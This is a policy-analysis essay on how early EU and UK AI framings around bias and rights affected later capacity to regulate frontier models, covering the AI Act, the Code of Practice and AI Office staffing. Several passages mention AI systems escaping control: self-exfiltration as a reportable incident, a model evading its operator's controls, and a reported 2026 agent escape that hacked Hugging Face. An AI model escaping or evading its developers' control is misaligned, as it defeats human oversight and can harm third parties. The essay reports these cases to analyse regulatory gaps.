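Some scores in the table rest on very few occurrences. A single occurrence of a word falls into 15 overlapping windows, and in the American texts "robustness" and "reliability" each fall into exactly 15, so each apparently occurs only once. "Finance" occurs six times. The European link between safety and health is better supported, since "health" occurs 83 times. The most frequent American term is "automated system", the central phrase of the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so the choice of documents may have tilted the sample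 towards civil rights.

Larger samples would still show little about capacity. Guo and Zhang themselves caution that policy texts record an ideal, which enforcement may not match. A study of wording can't show whether a government has people who can test a model, or whether a company would give them access. The words that appear near a single term also don't describe a whole law. In the European texts, "systemic risk" occurs 132 times and "fundamental rights" 135 times, so the newer agenda had clearly entered the vocabulary.

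The dates also weaken the case against the first framing, because the texts begin in 2023, after that framing was in place, and there is no earlier set for comparison. Guo and Zhang trace the differences to institutional logics much older than AI policy, which fits the outside-causes view at least as well. Supporters of the head-start view could also cite the Chinese texts, where "evaluation", "grading" and "filing" all appear close to "safety", and officials might apply those procedures to more dangerous models.

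### A head start from existing work

The head-start view grew out of a quarrel among researchers. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described two factions: "presentists", who wanted attention to go to existing AI, and "futurists", who worried about much more advanced systems. He proposed that they reconcile around their shared interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division a mistake. They argued that people worried about advanced AI should follow present policy because today's research, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People working on present harms could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those worried about advanced AI.

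That argument links early policy to later outcomes but does not show whether the effect is good or bad. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) is more useful here because it breaks the division between near- and long-term concerns into four scales. Researchers differ over how advanced the AI systems they study are, how far ahead they look for effects, how much uncertainty they accept, and how extreme a harm must be before it takes priority. An issue can fall at the near-term end of one scale and the long-term end of another. For example, the spread of today's data-hungry applications could change expectations of privacy for generations.

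Ignoring these distinctions has led people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it would come soon.

The four scales also help predict which government tools will transfer. A duty to document how a company trained a model should still work when models become more capable, but an audit that needs records of past decisions will work less well when there is more uncertainty. The head-start view is therefore more plausible for some tools than for others.

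*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further, arguing that harms from existing AI can magnify or complicate other existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. If so, some work on present harms also addresses catastrophic risk. But it is a position paper that proposes mechanisms without estimating the size of their effects, so a government can't use it to work out how much protection an extra bias auditor would provide.

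Stix and Maas offer the most practical version of the head-start view. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support the same measure for different reasons. Agreements of this kind made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. In AI policy, one person might want limits on publishing risky research because criminals could use it against vulnerable people, and another because it could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Both can back the limits without settling which worry matters more. Stix and Maas suggest that rules on military AI and disinformation could attract similar support.

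They also note that existing regulations are often "the second-best tools for rapidly confronting new AI challenges". They add that using them has pitfalls but is often better than waiting for new ones. Under a documentation duty, officials have a file to ask for, and a registry gives them the name of a company to call. Legislators can add an amendment on frontier models to a bill already before parliament, whereas a government with no bill must first find drafters, ministers and parliamentary time.

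The case also has some historical support. By the 1960s a group of technical and social scientists had formed to oppose defences against ballistic missiles. They agreed on concrete goals, kept up links with Soviet scientists and persuaded important officials, which helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Researchers in nanotechnology did worse. In 2003 a public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature, and Stix and Maas regard it as a missed chance to promote responsible development. These cases are evidence about how experts win influence, but they do not show that a regulator's skills carry over to a new subject.

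Some officials combined the two agendas. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, told a committee of the UK Parliament that he counted unacceptable bias in an AI as a safety risk. A government that defines safety this broadly can give old and new staff a common mission, but it can also claim to be working on AI safety while doing almost nothing about pathogens.

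A more damaging objection is that many governments had little to reuse. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes that many British regulators lacked the resources, powers and technical expertise to deal properly even with bias, privacy and misinformation. A government that never built a strong inspectorate for hiring tools could not redirect one towards frontier models. Defenders of the head-start view can fairly blame poor funding rather than the choice of subject, but this answer narrows their claim to governments that turned early concerns into powers, staff and procedures. Stix and Maas anticipated this weakness, fearing that agreements might settle on vague principles that would discourage open disagreement and produce no policies.

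### Laboratories, money, elections and shocks

On the outside-causes view, a government's influence over AI companies comes from factors such as market size and local developers, rather than from its early documents. Ritchie and colleagues observe that the United States has direct influence over the industry, the EU can shape its market, and China has economic weight and technological dynamism. Britain has none of these to the same degree, though it does have DeepMind in London. A ministry with an ideal framing but a small market and no local developer may still be unable to compel a company to give it access to a model.

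Shocks may even explain the first framings. Stix and Maas noted that by 2021 high-profile incidents had already driven changes in AI policy. The incidents they mentioned involved discrimination, secrecy and surveillance, and included the backlash against biased algorithms in the British visa system. Governments may have treated AI as a problem of bias largely because biased systems were the ones that had failed in public. ChatGPT then raised other concerns. If each new shock can replace the current agenda in this way, the first agenda matters no more than later ones.

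In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) extend this scepticism to the EU, where early language seems most influential. They argue that EU AI regulation is really meant to keep institutions stable, and that rights are a means to that end. Most scholars, they write, believe instead that a commitment to fundamental rights drives EU technology law. The best-known statement of that view is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's 2023 book *Digital Empires*.

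Mei and Sag start from the claim that laws respond to particular historical circumstances more than to timeless principles. Since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, they say, European states have tried to keep any one power from dominating the rest. They see the same aim in EU rules that limit national deficits and debt, and in the principle that the EU should act only where its member states cannot achieve a goal alone. AI could let one state outpace its neighbours, so European policymakers have reason to slow the disruption and manage its risks centrally. A shared language of rights helps them do this across countries with different traditions. Mei and Sag support their argument by comparing EU and American rules on privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation.

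If the institutional-stability argument is right, "fundamental rights" describes the wording of the EU's first framing but not its purpose. The argument suggests that catastrophic risk was always closer to the EU's real concerns than discrimination was. A Union mainly interested in containing large risks to its institutions would have turned to frontier models sooner or later, whatever its experts had written in 2018. The argument is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that the early framing was a hindrance.

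The historical part of the argument relies on centuries of diplomacy and offers little evidence from the people who drafted the AI Act. "Stability" is also so broad that almost any regulation could count as a search for it. More importantly for our question, a law can shape institutions whatever its drafters' motives. Mei and Sag note that France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million under European privacy law, and that British Airways was fined £20 million. An authority that collects such fines needs investigators and lawyers, and companies need staff to deal with them. Even if rights language began as a means to another end, it would still have helped build the state's capacity to enforce rules.

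Another problem for the outside-causes view is that ChatGPT was a common shock, so it can't by itself explain why governments reacted differently. Supporters of the view can reply that laboratories, budgets and elections also differ between countries. Five jurisdictions are too few to separate these influences statistically, so the order of events is more informative. If a government gains or loses capacity soon after an election while its early laws and agencies stay the same, the election is the better explanation.

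### Does attention to catastrophe displace present harms?

Critics also make the reverse of the hindrance argument, complaining that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harms that governments started with. Prunkl and Whittlestone reported this complaint in 2020, and it became more prominent after ChatGPT's release. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A 2024 commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS went further, arguing that longtermists, who prioritize improving the very long-term future, would rather discuss human extinction than regulate the AI used in hospitals and hiring, and that they wanted the opposite of an AI Act.

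AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) states the concern more moderately. The organisation works mainly on present and near-future harms but says it takes long-term risks seriously. It objects to the outsized attention given to superintelligence and artificial general intelligence while capable models already need urgent governance. This leaves plenty of room for cooperation on frontier models, since a model that can help with a cyberattack today is already a present problem.

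The displacement charge and the hindrance view share the assumption that work on one kind of harm takes attention, money and staff away from work on another. If that competition is strong, early work on bias may have crowded out work on severe risks, and the reverse may now be happening. If it is weak, both complaints are much less convincing, although problems with legal definitions would remain.

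*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues against the displacement charge step by step. One version is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from existing harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the link between the talk and the hype. ChatGPT drew interest and money into generative AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. The paper also questions whether more hype and investment would necessarily distract anyone from current harms. Another version concerns how companies frame AI's harms. In response, the paper notes that recent corporate communications show strong concern about immediate harms that affect companies' brands.

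The best direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through the platform Prolific, balanced the samples by ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

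Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

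Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the results, with p-values adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
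|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01), first study | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37), second study | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051), second study | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact points towards distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not reappear in the larger third study. The first study's result for capability also needs some caution, because Hoes and Gilardi later realised that their question might have mixed up likelihood and impact. Throughout, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

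These experiments are good evidence about readers' opinions shortly after they see a few headlines, but poor evidence about agencies. A participant can give both kinds of harm a high score, while a regulator with one vacancy must choose between a discrimination lawyer and a virologist. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

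Evidence about institutions is thinner. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the government had described its promised AI bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". This suggests competition for a place in legislation, though the bill was still being planned and had not yet displaced anything. *AI Safety* (2024) claims to find displacement in the wording of the AI Act debate. In the April 2021 draft, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people. The paper argues that by the December 2023 negotiations it referred more to the safety of the AI, and people had arguably become secondary. Guo and Zhang's word counts suggest otherwise, since "health" was still the closest neighbour of "safety" in their EU texts. The Act also ended up with rules for both hiring tools and the most capable models, so the newer subject did not displace the older one, at least in that statute.

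### Where the views part

Legal powers should transfer best to catastrophic risk when they apply to a company, like a general power to demand documents, and worst when they apply to a particular use of AI. The hindrance and head-start views can therefore each be right about different laws.

Skills transfer less easily, although a lawyer who has forced a company to hand over records about a hiring tool knows how to handle other reluctant companies. The views differ on whether experienced staff make it easier to bring in specialists and act on their findings, or keep recruiting people like themselves.

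Both camps can use the same data on political support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Someone who holds the hindrance view would expect voters to push governments back towards familiar harms. On the head-start view, less popular duties on frontier models could pass as part of a popular bill about children or jobs. The test doesn't show which view is right, because it measured what moves people and not how they would react to such a bill.

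An information system built to collect reports of one harm may also be able to collect reports of another. For example, a form with a free-text box, combined with a duty to report serious malfunctions, might lead to a report of a model that evades its operator's controls.

The three views make different predictions about jurisdictions after 2022:

| | Hindrance | Head start | Outside causes |
|---|---|---|---|
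| Legal powers | Governments with detailed early rules for uses are slower to reach frontier models | Governments with early laws or bills reach frontier models sooner than those starting from nothing | Powers depend on market size, local developers and the party in office |
| Skills | New specialists are few, or work apart from regulators who ignore their findings | Early staff help recruit specialists and act on their results | The number of specialists follows budgets and closeness to laboratories |
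| Political support | Groups that won the early rules resist sharing money and attention | The same groups support wider powers over the same companies | Support jumps after incidents and shifts after elections |
| Information | Officials hear of severe incidents late, through the press or the companies | Existing registries and reporting duties give early warning | Officials learn what their bargaining power lets them learn |

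If outside causes outweigh all four, jurisdictions with similar laboratories, money and politics should end up with similar capacity even if they began with different framings. A sudden change of government should also undo capacity built on a strong early framing about as easily as capacity built on a weak one. On the head-start view, capacity built on a strong framing should be harder to undo, because statutory powers and experienced permanent staff should outlast the ministers who put them in place.

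## The European Union: can a law about products and rights reach frontier models?

In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to demand documents from frontier developers, examine their models and fine them. On the hindrance view, the EU should have had trouble regulating frontier models, because its early plans for regulating particular uses of AI across the economy were the most detailed of the five jurisdictions', and a frontier model has no particular use. The legal texts show how much those plans contributed to the Commission's new powers and where legislators had to work around the plans.

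### From ethics guidelines to a product law

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination, accountability, and technical robustness and safety. By robustness and safety, the group mainly meant that systems should work reliably and resist attack. It also briefly recommended regular assessments of longer-term concerns, but noted in a footnote that many people considered ideas such as superintelligence unrealistic. The guidelines were voluntary, and the Commission did not build on that recommendation when it drafted a law.

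The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI only. An application would normally count as high-risk if it was used in a sector with significant dangers, such as health care or transport, and in a way that was itself risky. As an exception, hiring software would count as high-risk in every sector because of its possible effect on equal treatment at work.

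The EU chose binding rules while most regulators elsewhere were issuing ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The Commission's April 2021 proposal was largely a product-safety law, like those for toys or lifts. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that under this method, legislators set essential requirements, and standards bodies and industry experts turn them into technical detail. The provider, the company that develops the product or sells it under its own name, states an intended purpose in the instructions for use.

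The EU's limited powers partly explain this choice of form. National security remains the responsibility of member states, but the EU can harmonise the rules of its single market under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Parliament's official summary lists legal certainty for investors and a single market for AI among the proposal's aims, alongside safety and fundamental rights. Even if the Commission had started out worrying about biological weapons, it would probably still have written something that looked like a market regulation.

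### A hiring tool and a frontier model under the 2021 draft

An annex to the draft listed the high-risk uses, including systems "intended to be used for recruitment or selection of natural persons", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*. Examples were software that filters applications or evaluates candidates in interviews. Before selling such a tool, its provider would have had to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and make sure a person could oversee the tool. It would then have checked its own compliance, without the independent auditor that New York City requires, and entered the tool in a public EU database. National authorities would have enforced these duties. JD Supra's *Proposed AI Regulation* gives a maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for most breaches.

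The frontier model of the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered to outside developers since June 2020. It could write advertisements, answer questions and produce simple code, so it had no single intended purpose and matched nothing on the draft's list of high-risk uses. If a software company had built a CV filter on GPT-3, it would have been the provider of a high-risk system and would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen, while OpenAI would have had almost no duties. The draft also had no category for a model that might help someone make a weapon, because its list was based on the uses that sellers intend.

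| | Hiring tool, 2021 draft | Frontier model, 2021 draft | Frontier model, final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings it under the law | Its intended purpose | Nothing, until someone gives it a listed purpose | Its general abilities, which the law presumes to be high-impact above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Checks before sale | The provider assesses its own compliance | None | The provider tests the model and assesses systemic risks |
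| Information for authorities | Database entry, documentation, reports of serious incidents | None | Notification, documentation, reports of serious incidents |
| Enforcer | National authorities | None | The Commission, through its AI Office |

### How general-purpose models entered the bill

Legislators at first left out general-purpose AI. In late 2021 the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws, circulated a compromise text with a new Article 52a. Under this article, general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose, so a company that merely sold one would have had no duties under the main rules. In spring 2022 a French draft instead applied several of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that someone might use for a high-risk purpose.

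The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament followed in June 2023, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). Ministers had already settled their text when ChatGPT came out, days before the Council's vote. They left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk duties should apply to general-purpose systems, and exempted any provider that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions. Ministers were still thinking about specific applications, such as hiring tools, and a model mattered to them only if someone might build a risky application on it.

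The Parliament had longer to react to ChatGPT. Its text put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", who would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, however the model was later used. The Parliament had already added fundamental rights to the Act and, according to Chun and colleagues, did so against pressure from the Commission. In this case, then, the main supporters of the early framing also supported the new duties, as the head-start view would predict.

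Since 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, had been asking legislators to cover general-purpose systems. Large American companies mostly wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that used the models. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, which was a fair reading of the draft at the time.

The model rules nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had warned that binding rules would hold back European companies. The three governments also argued that the AI Act was meant to regulate applications of AI, and that the risks lay in those applications rather than in the technology. Fear of falling behind probably mattered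 more to them than this argument, but the early framing had made the argument respectable.

In December, after three days of talks, negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. All providers would have to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only providers of the most capable models would have safety duties, and providers could show that they complied by following a code of practice. The Parliament got the binding rules it wanted, with the narrow top tier that the three governments had sought. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

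### Which models carry the extra duties

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the final definition, under which a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider puts it on the market. This definition meant that the chapter did not have to depend on a model's intended purpose. A model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes it has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

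A common way to estimate training compute is to allow six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). About two of the six go on running the model and four on working out how to adjust it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

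or 3.6 times the threshold. With the same data, a model would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but only about 300 billion training tokens, so its total was roughly 3.2 × 10²³, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

*Regulating AI Agents* explains that a provider must notify the AI Office as soon as it expects a model in training to exceed the compute threshold. The provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that it considers just as capable. The Commission's power gives the EU some protection if the threshold becomes a less accurate measure of capability.

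The Act is less clear about how much a regulator has to prove. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that any model near the frontier would then qualify, even one with nearly perfect safeguards. The paper therefore reads the Act as also requiring that the model actually pose a systemic risk, as defined in a different article. On this reading, a company with good safeguards would have grounds to contest its model's classification, and a small regulatory office might have to spend months on that argument before it could start addressing the risks.

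The definition of systemic risk combines the old agenda with the new one. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it covers serious effects on the Union market from a model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage, mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" in the same sentence. The chapter therefore gives officials legal power to work on either subject, but it doesn't settle which one gets the staff.

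### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Providers must also assess and reduce risks from the development, sale or use of the models. They must track and report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack (SpringLex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024).

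These sentences leave most of the practical questions open. Independent experts answered many of them in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. They drew it up for the Commission with around a thousand participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter first writes a framework that states which levels of risk it will accept. For each new model, it must identify possible systemic risks, test for them and decide whether they are acceptable before release. It sends the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning. Outside evaluators must normally examine the model as well, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The company must also report incidents within deadlines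 that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, with five days for a serious security breach, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Early drafts of the Code put large-scale discrimination in the same group. The drafters later moved it, over the objections of civil rights groups, to a wider set of risks that a company considers when deciding what else to assess. Here the newer focus on catastrophic risk did lower the priority of discrimination, even though the law had begun with it.

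The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that it can expect more numerous and more detailed requests for information.

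### Powers from August 2026

The model duties began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict the model or take it off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

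Some of this machinery came from areas of EU law that have little to do with AI. If a company offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this procedure to one in competition law. He also points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, though it fined nobody in the first year. The staff in charge of that law had years of experience enforcing competition law. This supports a version of the head-start view, but the useful experience came from handling large companies and owed little to the EU's early work on AI.

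The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, so the date of 29 August given in some accounts must be wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that officials had asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access outside evaluators received, and how they monitored use after release. She did not name the companies.

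More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Most of the letters sent in the first use of the new powers therefore concerned an ordinary commercial dispute, though a question about model theft may take far more expertise to follow up. A company that ignores a first request receives a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that one too. No fines had followed when Mätzler wrote in December. The office has said it prefers to start with technical discussions with companies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor.

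The office can also get information from sources other than a company's own reports. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that it can interview a company's staff during an investigation and that whistleblowers can contact it confidentially. Mätzler adds that businesses which build on a model have their own reporting channel. An engineer who sees a worrying test result can therefore report it, an option the 2021 draft would not have offered for a model without a listed use.

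### The older rules fall behind

The model rules took effect on schedule, but the rules for hiring tools were delayed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to simplify the Act. Under the final version, the main duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028. Official reasons for the delay included missing technical standards. Companies had also complained about the cost of compliance.

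The Commission marked hiring software for strict regulation in February 2020, and the main duties will not apply until nearly eight years later. Duties for frontier models took less than two years to go from the Parliament's vote in June 2023 to a finished law, and about another two to become enforceable. If an established framing protects its own rules, the rules for hiring tools should have been better protected than those for frontier models.

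The European Commission's *AI Act* page still explains why rules are necessary with the example of a job applicant whom an AI system may have unfairly disadvantaged. The Act's protection for that applicant will take effect later than the AI Office's powers over frontier models did.

National preparations were slow as well. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's public list named contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, seven months after the deadline for appointing them. National authorities enforce most of the rules on uses of AI, while the Commission alone enforces those on general-purpose models. The omnibus added to the AI Office's work by putting it in charge of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model.

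### Who does the work

Published counts of the AI Office's staff differ because some cover the whole office, which also handles subjects such as innovation and international coordination, while others cover only its AI safety unit, which deals with systemic risk. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), by a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, gave an early count. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reported a later one from Virkkunen's reply to Parliament. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted only the unit that would use the new powers over models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the *New York Times* investigation that produced the newest figure.

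| Date | Whole AI Office | Staff on the Act or on model safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the Act as a whole | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | No figure | 36 in the unit using the model powers | Stan |
| September 2026 | No figure | About 40 in the AI safety unit | Uuk |

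McNeil also reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The safety unit still had about 40 people in September, so most of the 38 had either not arrived or were working elsewhere, unless the two figures cover largely the same people. Either way, dozens of officials were working full-time on severe risks from frontier models. Voss had wanted more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

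Money was part of the problem. Transformer puts the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of what Britain's institute started with. Advertised salaries were about $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at very low rates, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Rigid pay scales left little room to offer more. Applications took months, so some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Only EU citizens could apply, and officials felt pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. The office has since filled it.

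None of these obstacles has much to do with bias or fundamental rights. The EU's staff rules are far older than its AI policy, and a Commission worried about pathogens from the start would have offered the same salaries to the same small pool of citizens. The office also didn't mainly recruit the kinds of people the early framing would suggest. It advertised for technology specialists in March 2024 and for legal and policy staff only in December. Its first safety recruit was Jan Brauner, an AI researcher from Oxford, and Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

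Hiring rules are only part of the explanation. Voss notes that Virkkunen had promised 200 staff to enforce the Digital Services Act by the end of 2025, and that team works for the same Commission under broadly the same staff rules. The largest platforms pay an annual fee towards their supervision under that law, whereas the AI Act has no such fee for model developers. Political priority and a reliable source of money can evidently overcome some of the obstacles. The simpler explanation for the difference is that the platform law came first and had its own income, although one might also attribute it to the early framing, because the Commission was used to thinking of harm from technology as a matter of online platforms.

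### Accidents before release

The early framing is more clearly connected to a gap in the law's scope. Product-safety rules apply once a company puts a product on the market, and the chapter on general-purpose models keeps that trigger. The law's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Much of the danger from a frontier model may arise during that period.

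The question became practical after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that the developer of an escaped agent had put it into service. The article also reports the Commission's answer. An unnamed official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said that it could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market.

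The Act's text partly supports both sides. Providers must notify the office while a model is still in training, and Article 55 refers to risks from development. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also explains that an exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that uses such a model only in its own operations may therefore count as having placed it on the market. It is harder to count an isolated test as placing a model on the market.

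The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. Governments address that danger with biosafety rules, which apply to a laboratory whether or not it sells anything. EU legislators were working from product law and had no equivalent rule to copy. California's legislators, who wrote a separate law about catastrophic risk, asked large developers to report on risks from internal use. The early framing plausibly explains this gap in EU law, though negotiators in 2023 could have chosen another trigger.

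The biological model ESM3 seems to fall outside the systemic-risk category because the Commission's recent guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video as a criterion. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* suggests that the Commission could designate the model directly, or revise the guidelines to include models that perform many distinct tasks within one scientific field.

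### A bill already in motion

The early framing helped mainly because it meant a bill was already before the Parliament when ChatGPT appeared. The Act entered into force about 53 months after the White Paper, and the powers over models followed two years later. If the Commission had begun with a White Paper in December 2022 and moved at the same speed, a law would have entered into force in spring 2027, with the powers following in 2029.

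That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, because the EU can move faster when it wants to. The omnibus went from proposal to law in less than nine months. But that package gave companies more time to comply, so it was easier to agree on than new duties would have been.

The political mood had also changed. According to the *New York Times* investigation that Uuk summarises, fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation, as did shortages of staff and money. In September 2026 the Commission had still not decided whether to strengthen its rules, given the possible cost if other countries did not follow. Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which lobbied for the model rules and has an interest in seeing them enforced, but the delay of the high-risk rules supports this account. A Commission that hesitated to enforce existing duties on hiring software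 would have been unlikely to propose a new law on frontier models. Because the bill was already under negotiation in 2023, supporters could add duties on frontier models while governments were still alarmed by ChatGPT.

The bill did not guarantee the result. If France, Germany and Italy had held out in December 2023, it could have become a detailed law on hiring tools with only a voluntary code for frontier models. The AI Office might have had a similar number of staff but no power to make OpenAI or Anthropic answer its questions.

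## The United Kingdom: does a new body escape the old framing?

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the EU was already negotiating an AI bill, while the British government had decided it did not need one. A year later Britain opened the world's first AI safety institute and hired specialists in frontier models to run its tests. It gave the institute no legal powers, and the older regulators carried on as before.

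### Bias first, through existing regulators

The government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018. The centre could only give advice, and ministers never put it on a statutory footing, as they had said they would. Its best-known work was a review of bias in algorithmic decisions, published in November 2020, which covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The reviewers wanted public bodies to have a legal duty to disclose when algorithms influenced significant decisions about people. They saw no need for a new regulator or Act of Parliament to deal with bias itself, because equality and data protection law already applied.

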